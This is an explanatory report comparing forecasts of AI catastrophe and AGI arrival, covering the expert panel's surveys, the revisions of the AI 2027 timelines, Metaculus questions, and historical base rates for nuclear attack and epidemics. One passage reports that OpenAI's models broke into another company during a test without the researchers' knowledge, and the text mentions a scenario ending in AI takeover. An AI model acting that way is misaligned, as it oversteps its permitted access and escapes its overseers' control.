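The tournament's short-run results do not show whether superforecasters' or experts' forecasts for 2100 are more trustworthy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups scored about equally overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. However, Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that superforecasters have underestimated recent AI progress more than experts have.

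### The expert panel in 2026

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes regular surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society. Many of the questions resolve within a few years, so others will be able to check the panel's record. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the Normal Tech essay, objects to forecasts of AI extinction but not to forecasting in general. He advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable.

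The ninth wave of questions, open from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered catastrophic risk. Panelists considered two versions of the world in 2030: a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. They also gave unconditional forecasts, which appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

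| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert thinks there is a 90% chance of reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe, even if machines overtake the best humans by 2030. The rapid forecasts imply an average annual risk of about 0.22% from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, 0.21% from then to 2050, and 0.11% for the rest of the century. The risk probably rises during the first period, because the most capable systems would exist only toward its end.

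It would be natural to conclude that experts expect the danger to halve after 2050, but the medians cannot show that. The middle answer for 2050 may come from a different person than the middle answer for 2100. Here are three invented forecasters whose medians match the panel's:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| B | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| C | 4% | 8% | 40% |
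| Median | 1% | 5% | 10% |

B and C think the annual risk will be higher after 2050 than in the twenty years before, and only A thinks it will be lower. The annual risk calculated from the medians nevertheless falls from 0.21% to 0.11%. To learn how experts spread the risk over time, one would have to calculate each person's annual risks and then take the median.

The institute describes the difference between slow and rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, but slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a conditional forecast does not by itself answer a causal question. For instance, progress might be rapid because governments chose not to regulate, and weak regulation could also make a catastrophe more likely at any given speed. Panelists who reasoned this way would give a higher figure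 for rapid progress partly because it suggests weak regulation. Panelists also thought that speed itself adds danger, but the two medians don't show how much of the difference is due to speed.

Panelists disagreed about whether AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into adopting protective rules. Panelists also had to decide which disasters to blame on AI. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow. Panelists who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming involved in so much that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If terrorists engineered a pandemic with a chatbot's help, one panelist might count it as an AI catastrophe and another as a biological one, so part of the disagreement about AI risk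 may be about labels.

These experts are less worried than the AI experts of 2022. The panel's unconditional median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5%, compared with 12% in 2022. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the panel gave 10%, compared with 20% from the 2022 experts and 9% from the superforecasters. The choice of experts can evidently change the estimate by a factor of two, so these differences don't show that experts grew less worried over the four years. The tournament recruited people who study existential risk, while the panel draws on a broader group that includes economists and industry leaders. The questions were also worded differently.

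### Smaller disasters and other kinds of harm

The panel is far more confident that AI will cause serious harm on a smaller scale. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. The superforecasters gave the highest estimate, which suggests that their low 2022 forecasts of catastrophe did not come from a general belief that AI is safe.

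If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Panelists most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)* that smaller losses, which people can observe, may be evidence about larger risks. That may be true, but the gap between 50 deaths and 800 million is enormous. A faulty power-grid controller could easily cause 50 deaths, and this would be almost no evidence about the risk of 800 million.

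If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies now among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

The next wave, from June 16 to July 7, covered benefits instead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The forecast for annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 is 500,000 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. These forecasts are compatible with a 10% chance of catastrophe, because someone who expects long, healthy lives in the other 90% of futures would still forecast a high life expectancy.

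### When the panel expects AGI

In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that this would happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Multiplying by 80% removes the condition, but only roughly, because these are again medians of separate answers. The chance of AGI is then about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional date of 2047.

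This demanding definition requires an AI system to be on sale and to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but only the average architect would not qualify. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do most office work, and expects it in 2030, may therefore disagree with the panel less than the dates suggest.

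Panelists have raised their expectations of AI's impact. The institute twice asked them to rate its likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity, a "technology of the century", is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring 2026 wave, the median expert also predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before that wave closed, METR estimated that an Anthropic model could already succeed at that rate on tasks that take 3.1 hours.

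The AGI question measures what machines will be able to do only indirectly, through what panelists will say. An earlier question of this type caused a dispute. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute then reported that experts saw a 23% chance of it.

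A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected in November 2025 that the two statements mean different things. For example, one panelist might be certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case between moderate and rapid progress, so that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. She would answer 23%, although she sees no chance that most of the panel will. Another panelist might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. He would also answer 23%, because that is the average share he expects, but only his answer is a probability of rapid progress.

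The critic was right, and the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the results. The correction matters for catastrophe forecasts because anyone combining the slow and rapid figures into an overall risk cannot use the 23% as the probability of rapid progress. The AGI question does not have this problem, because its answer is the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

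### After the summer of 2026

Alarm about AI rose sharply soon after these surveys. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers then reported similar incidents. In September, a Bloomberg article, which insider.gr published in Greek as *Bloomberg*, still relied on the panel's late-spring forecasts as the best available attempt to quantify the danger. The ninth wave had closed on June 10 and the tenth, which covered benefits, on July 7, so neither can show whether the incidents changed the experts' views.

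The institute's later forecasts come from AI models. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook asks four leading models for the probability of various disasters and reports the median. On September 10, 2026, the median for an AI catastrophe was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, it was 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. The median for an AI catastrophe in the coming year was close to zero even though the models made their forecasts after the incidents and had access to reports about them.

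The difference between their 6% for 2050 and the experts' 2% may come from the change of forecasters rather than the incidents. The dashboard has no spring figure for comparison because the institute launched it only in September. The four models also gave different forecasts for 2050, including 1.5% from Anthropic's Opus 5 and 7.5% from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The reason to take these models' forecasts seriously is their record on other questions. In July 2026 one AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. But such tests can only score questions that resolve fairly soon, so they don't show how well either a model or a superforecaster can judge the year 2050. The models' forecasts are also not independent of the human ones. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches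 the web and reads sources before it answers, and the sources available to it include the tournament and the panel.

The models also forecast how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected over the next six months. When each model assumed a level of progress to which it assigned only a 25% chance of being exceeded, the forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. This result needs extra caution because, according to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and the researchers expected gradual improvement.

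The dashboard updates weekly, so it could eventually show how forecasts respond to events. In October, Harford put its figure for an AI catastrophe by 2050 at less than 5%, compared with 6% in September. If the median did fall by that much, the change was still far smaller than the gap between the four models' highest and lowest forecasts.

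## Models and prediction platforms that date the arrival of advanced AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AGI around 2050. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used trends in AI performance to conclude in November that AI able to replace every human AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, give dates between these two. Some people who warn of imminent disaster rely on the earliest of these dates, so it matters how forecasters produce them, even though the arrival of advanced AI is not itself a catastrophe.

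### How a trend becomes a date

METR gives AI models software tasks and measures how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time or, on a stricter version, 80% of the time. METR calls this length a "time horizon", although it isn't a date. It has grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a level that matters.

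The level used in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the "automated coder", an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. If *H* is the task length today, *K* is the length an automated coder would need to manage and *D* is the doubling time, the wait is

*T* = *D* × log₂(*K* / *H*)

Suppose, hypothetically, that on January 1, 2027 the best AI can complete eight-hour tasks, and that an automated coder must complete tasks of 2,048 hours, about a working year. Task length must then grow 256-fold, which takes eight doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the automated coder arrives after 56 months, in September 2031. If each takes four months, it arrives after 32 months, in September 2029. The three-month difference in doubling time moves the date by two years because it applies to all eight doublings.

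Forecasts that assume steady doubling leave out AI's effect on AI research. Models that write code and run experiments may help their developers build the next model sooner. On the four-month trend, the first four doublings would take 16 months. If this help then made progress 1.5 times as fast, the remaining four would take under 11 months.

The curve might also bend upward if, as the AI Futures Project expects, AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length. The measured length should then reach infinity at some point, which an exponential curve never does. One way to represent this is to make each doubling take 10% less time than the one before.

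| Assumption | Doubling time starts at seven months | Doubling time starts at four months |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling, one working year required | September 2031 | September 2029 |
| Progress 1.5 times as fast after the fourth doubling | November 2030 | March 2029 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | April 2030 | November 2028 |
| Steady doubling, three working years required | August 2032 | March 2030 |

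The forecasts in the table range from late 2028 to the summer of 2032, even though they all start from the same AI doing the same eight-hour tasks.

The group's actual model also allows for shortages of chips, money and energy, which could slow the trend. It runs many simulations with different inputs and produces a range of dates. It also estimates how long AI will take, once the automated coder exists, to acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The group calls an AI with the taste of the best human researcher a "superhuman AI researcher". A company would rather rely on such systems alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A later milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The group says that data determine only some of the model's inputs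 and the rest are intuitive guesses.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how the next few years might go, published in April 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's summary in *Our first project*, AI takes over all coding in early 2027, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, follows late that year. The scenario has two endings, an AI takeover and a rough sort of utopia.

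The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely single year, and their medians were later, though many readers took 2027 as their best estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors gave Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion as 2028 and put the rest of the team's in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Kokotajlo's median had become a year later while the team was writing the scenario, and they kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. The same essay suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", in which about four in five possible futures would be slower.

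A forecast's median can fall later than its most likely year when much of the probability is spread over a long period afterwards. Suppose a forecaster gives the intelligence explosion an 8% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later years and the possibility that it never happens. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The forecaster also gives a 72% chance that the explosion won't have happened by the end of 2027.

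AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which contains the calculations behind the scenario, estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding version of the automated coder. One method extended METR's trend. The other estimated when AI would max out a test of AI research tasks, then added time for the gap between test questions and real work. These methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but Eli Lifland, one of the authors, distrusted them enough to put his own median at 2030. FutureSearch's *ai 2027* describes that forecasting group's part in writing the timelines forecast. The group gave less probability to an early date than the AI Futures team did.

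### Later, then sooner

In December 2025 the group replaced its model, and its new median date for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from a new way of modeling how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and less came from new evidence about AI. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* presented the revision as the delay of a "doom timeline" and quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030".

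Three months later, the forecasts shifted back to earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited a new version of METR's measurements, results from newly tested models and a shorter doubling time, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4. Based on his impression of a new Anthropic model, Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate.

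By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become unhappy with task length as their main guide. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

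| Published | Milestone | Authors' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Most likely year 2027; Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Lifland's median mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028, from late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors think 2027 likely |

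The dates in the table are for different milestones, so they do not form a single series. The last revision is larger than it looks, because a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, yet the authors now expect one before the date Kokotajlo gave in April for an automated coder.

### How the scenario compares with events

The authors also grade their scenario by comparing how far various measures have moved with how far they had moved by the same date in the scenario. A grade of 100% would mean that real progress was keeping pace with the scenario. Their latest overall grade, from August 2026, is roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they include and how they average them.

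The blog Second Thoughts objected to an earlier grade of 65% because most of it came from benchmark scores and data center construction, while AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The objection is serious because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. The authors' side replied that the revenue of leading AI companies, then at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it. In August the authors said part of the shortfall arose because they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. They also counted the scenario's account of China in mid-2026 as more of a miss, since the Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects.

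### The November 2026 update

The November post is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Its main evidence is a report that METR published on November 5, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They studied an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on many tests.

*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward. METR estimated that the new pace was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also made what it called a guess that around 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would make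 progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as before.

In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. That lead applies to only one measure, and the overall grade is still 70–90%.

They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

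| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

After weighing these results with other evidence, the authors all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median moved from about 2030 to 2027. The authors are divided on whether AI will match the best human experts across the board ("top-expert-dominating AI") before 2028, with estimates of the chance ranging from 35% to 65%.

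The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about their own work. If those figures are too high, most of the dates are too early. The February 2027 result also comes from a model that had just made a large error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They acknowledge that the modeling may contain mistakes but doubt any would overturn the main finding.

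### Objections to the model and its evidence

Critics have complained since 2025 that the group's dates depend on the assumed shape of the curve and on the level that counts as success. One critic found several errors in the original model. The authors agreed to fix most of them and paid a $500 bounty, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

The authors have since accepted much of the general criticism. In August they called it a "huge" weakness that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They also acknowledged that disagreement over how sharply the curve bends can produce vastly different predictions. In response, they added the uplift and revenue methods. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three,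 and the authors concede that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that fit their existing views. The model's strength is that critics can inspect each assumption and see how changing it affects the predicted date.

Outsiders cannot check the main evidence for the November update. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important data from the public version of METR's report, on the grounds that competitors could use them. The removed data include the evidence for METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration. Unreleased models are also part of the evidence, and Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single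 jump, with a model called Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) asks how much of the acceleration AI caused. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now thinks the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments probably explains about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does. METR did not rule this out, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In one published model, doubling this computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in AI's help.

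Tadepalli also distrusts what researchers report about their own speed. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff put the speed-up from AI as high as twelvefold by October. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its staff about such a trade, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. From this, Tadepalli estimates a speed-up of about 1.3 times in individual work and only 1.10 to 1.12 times in overall progress, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

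Multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives a pace about 1.4 times the old one. This is well below METR's central estimate of 1.9 but within the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR would not find surprising. The survey covered a different company, so it doesn't establish what happened at Anthropic. It shows that two reasonable ways of asking researchers how much AI helps them can give answers that differ several-fold.

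Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trend itself. Figures from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI succeeds at in everyday research are much shorter than those it succeeds at on METR's tests. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend would predict. Tests tend to use tasks with a clear right answer that a computer can mark, and these are less common in real work. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, the company the November update mostly relies on, so the two sides are partly describing different workplaces.

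These objections make a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 less likely, but still plausible. Zvi, who thinks AI progress is dangerously fast, puts the chance below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat this possibility as the expected outcome.

### Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone submit forecasts and publishes a combined date that changes as people revise them. People often cite two of its questions as forecasts of when AGI will arrive. On July 26, 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 23, 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900.

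The weaker version requires one system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation
- a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, at the level of the top quarter of students
- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the system must learn to explore from less than 100 hours of play

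Chatbots reached the SAT standard years ago, so the date depends largely on the other three tests and on whether anyone runs all four on a single system. A company could automate most of its office work with AI that doesn't meet these conditions.

The stricter version includes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, broad exams in academic subjects and a set of programming problems. It also requires the system to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. An AI that outperformed every human researcher but could not assemble the car would not count. This requirement could explain part of the four-year gap between the two dates.

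In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The two dates from July fall on either side of that year. Because the combined forecast draws on both platforms, comparing it with the July dates cannot show whether Metaculus forecasters changed their minds. The July forecasts also predate METR's report on Anthropic by more than three months.

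### Why the dates differ by decades

Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are for different events. The AI Futures Project's forecast is for a system that one company could build and keep private, while Metaculus's is for a public announcement. The expert panel's date of 2050 is for an affordable product already on sale, and the surveyed AI researchers' date of 2042 is for machines that can also do physical tasks.

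The forecasts also assume different things about what people will do. Since August the AI Futures Project has assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible. A Metaculus forecaster has to allow for new laws, a war over Taiwan's chip factories or a voluntary pause, any of which would push the date later. The researchers answered in December 2024, nearly two years before the November update, and did not know about the models that changed Kokotajlo's mind.

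New measurements can move a model's date by years even when its structure stays the same. The AI Futures Project describes an older model by the researcher Tom Davidson that estimated how much computing power AGI would need and how automation would speed up research. The model originally gave a date of 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and with recent figures for both, the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

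A single date also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. In December 2025, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The middle 80% of his forecast covered almost six decades, more than the gap between most published medians.

The hardest disagreement to resolve is about what happens after AI takes over AI research. In the AI Futures model, systems that excel at research soon learn to do everything else. Tadepalli points out that people who think AGI is far off usually reject this idea. They think AI will need data from laboratories, courts, factories and hospitals that it cannot collect faster by writing better code. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so someone with this view could accept its estimate and still expect AGI around 2050.

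## Historical frequencies of nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so people forecasting one have to rely on trends and judgment. Nuclear weapons, epidemics, volcanoes and asteroids have records, some spanning millions of years, that forecasters can use to estimate base rates. The reliability of these rates depends on how many events the record contains and how closely the future resembles the past.

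### Eighty years without a nuclear attack

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A simple way to turn that record into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, which takes its name from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* years at

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

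No nuclear attack occurred in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, so the chance of at least one in the following ten years is 10/91, or about 11%. The chance in the first of those ten years is 1/82, or 1.2%.

The rule treats the annual risk *r* as constant but unknown. The forecaster starts by considering every value of *r* between 0 and 1 equally likely, then gives more weight to values that fit the record better. The chance of 80 years without an attack is (1 − *r*)^80, which is 45% if the annual risk is 1% but only 0.02% if it is 10%. The forecaster then calculates the chance of ten more years without an attack for each value of *r* and takes the weighted average, which is 81/91. The chance of at least one attack is therefore 10/91.

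The estimate depends on the starting assumption and the starting date. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior instead, which gives more weight to risks near 0 and near 1, and it lowers the ten-year chance to about 6%. If the record begins in 1945 and counts that year as one with an attack, Laplace's method gives about 21%. There is a case for leaving 1945 out, since only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. But three defensible treatments of the same history give estimates that differ by a factor of almost four.

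The annual risk of nuclear war has probably not been constant either. The world's stockpile peaked at over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and has since fallen to about 12,500, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's review *Extinction of the human species* (2025). But in recent years, tensions between nuclear powers have grown and important treaties have lapsed.

Laplace's rule also gives a single nuclear attack the same probability as a global nuclear catastrophe, because neither has happened since 1945. It gives an 11% chance over ten years that a nuclear weapon kills anyone in war, that a nuclear war kills ten million people, and that one kills 800 million. These estimates could all be right only if any attack were certain to grow into a war that killed a tenth of humanity.

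The risk of a global catastrophe from nuclear war is the chance of an attack, multiplied by the chance that it escalates and the chance that the resulting war kills enough people. If, for illustration, one attack in four led to a large nuclear exchange and one exchange in five killed a tenth of humanity, an 11% chance of an attack would mean about a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study, collects separate forecasts of nuclear use and the escalation that might follow.

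The number of deaths depends partly on how severe a nuclear winter would be, which climate scientists still dispute. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team's estimates that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another team expects less soot to reach the upper atmosphere and predicts a less severe outcome.

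### Experts on nuclear catastrophe

Specialists can consider alliances, weapons and current conflicts, which a count of years without nuclear war leaves out. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters on behalf of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. That death toll is one-eightieth of the threshold for a global catastrophe.

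The median answer was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public. If the risk is constant over time, these figures imply annual risks of about 0.25%, 0.05% and 0.5%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

Specialists have given higher figures for smaller events. In 1997 the median estimate among 11 nuclear experts was a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, or about 0.7% a year. In 2005 the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year, and none occurred in that time. The 1.2% from Laplace's rule lies between these two rates.

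Superforecasters seem to have paid less attention to the size of the event. In the 2022 tournament, a different group of them gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is about 0.05% a year, roughly the same as in the 2024 survey, for an event eighty times as large. Some may have expected most of the danger to come after 2045, but similar answers to different questions suggest that numbers this small are imprecise.

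Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events before 2030 would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045.

| Event before 2030 | Experts' median chance of the event | Median change in their forecast of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 4 times as high |
| Nuclear launch by a country that wrongly thinks it is under attack | 1.3% | 3 times as high |
| Accidental nuclear explosion | 1% | None |
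| Conflict between Russia and the US with over 500 deaths in a year | 5% | 3.1 times as high |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 times as high |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 times as high |

A deliberate attack would raise a 5% forecast of a war with ten million deaths to about 20%, so a typical expert thinks the world would probably still avoid such a war. After an accidental explosion, about half the experts would raise their forecasts, but roughly 15% of participants would lower them, because an accident might frighten governments into taking precautions.

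These medians do not fit together well. The experts' answers imply roughly a 2.3% chance of a deliberate or mistaken attack before 2030. At that rate, the chance of an attack before 2045 would be about 8%. If each attack had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be under 2%, well below the 5% they gave. The medians may come from different people, and some experts may expect the danger to grow after 2030. But individuals also gave inconsistent answers. Williams and colleagues discarded at least one contradictory forecast from 50 of the 151 participants, although the discarded forecasts made up less than 5% of all those they analyzed.

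The experts' median estimate was that six policies, including a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, would together halve the risk. They gave the network only a 15% chance of going ahead.

### Four centuries of epidemics

Epidemics have a much fuller record. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues analyzed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and effective treatments changed how epidemics end.

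They measured each epidemic's intensity, which is deaths per year divided by the world's population. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, the most intense on record, killed about 5.7 people per thousand each year. The team then estimated how intensity varies among epidemics and how many epidemics occur in a year. They used these estimates to calculate the chance that at least one epidemic exceeds a given intensity in any one year.

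The team found that the chance of an epidemic falls slowly as its intensity rises. Among severe epidemics, those that reach ten times a given intensity are still about a fifth as common as those that reach that intensity. A forecaster who assumed that epidemics cluster around a typical size, as people's heights do, would badly underestimate the chance of a huge one. The death counts are uncertain, especially the older ones, but the pattern held when the team randomly changed each epidemic's intensity by up to 50%.

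The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the centuries, so the present-day estimates are based on the count from 2000 to 2019.

| Epidemic at least as intense as | Average interval | Annual risk | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 at its actual death rate | 59 years | 1.7% | 16% |
| COVID-19 without measures to slow its spread | 209 years | 0.5% | 5% |
| The 1918 influenza | 400 years | 0.25% | 2.5% |

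The second row relies on modeling that suggests COVID-19 could have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries if nobody had tried to stop it. That row is probably the better guide to how often a virus as dangerous as COVID-19 appears, since people in earlier centuries could do little to slow an epidemic. At that rate, a person who lives to 100 has a 38% chance of experiencing one.

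Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, a popular account of this research, gives the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 as 2% and concludes that someone born in 2000 had about a 38% chance of experiencing one "by now". In the original paper, the 38% covers a whole century, so the popular account makes such pandemics seem several times as frequent.

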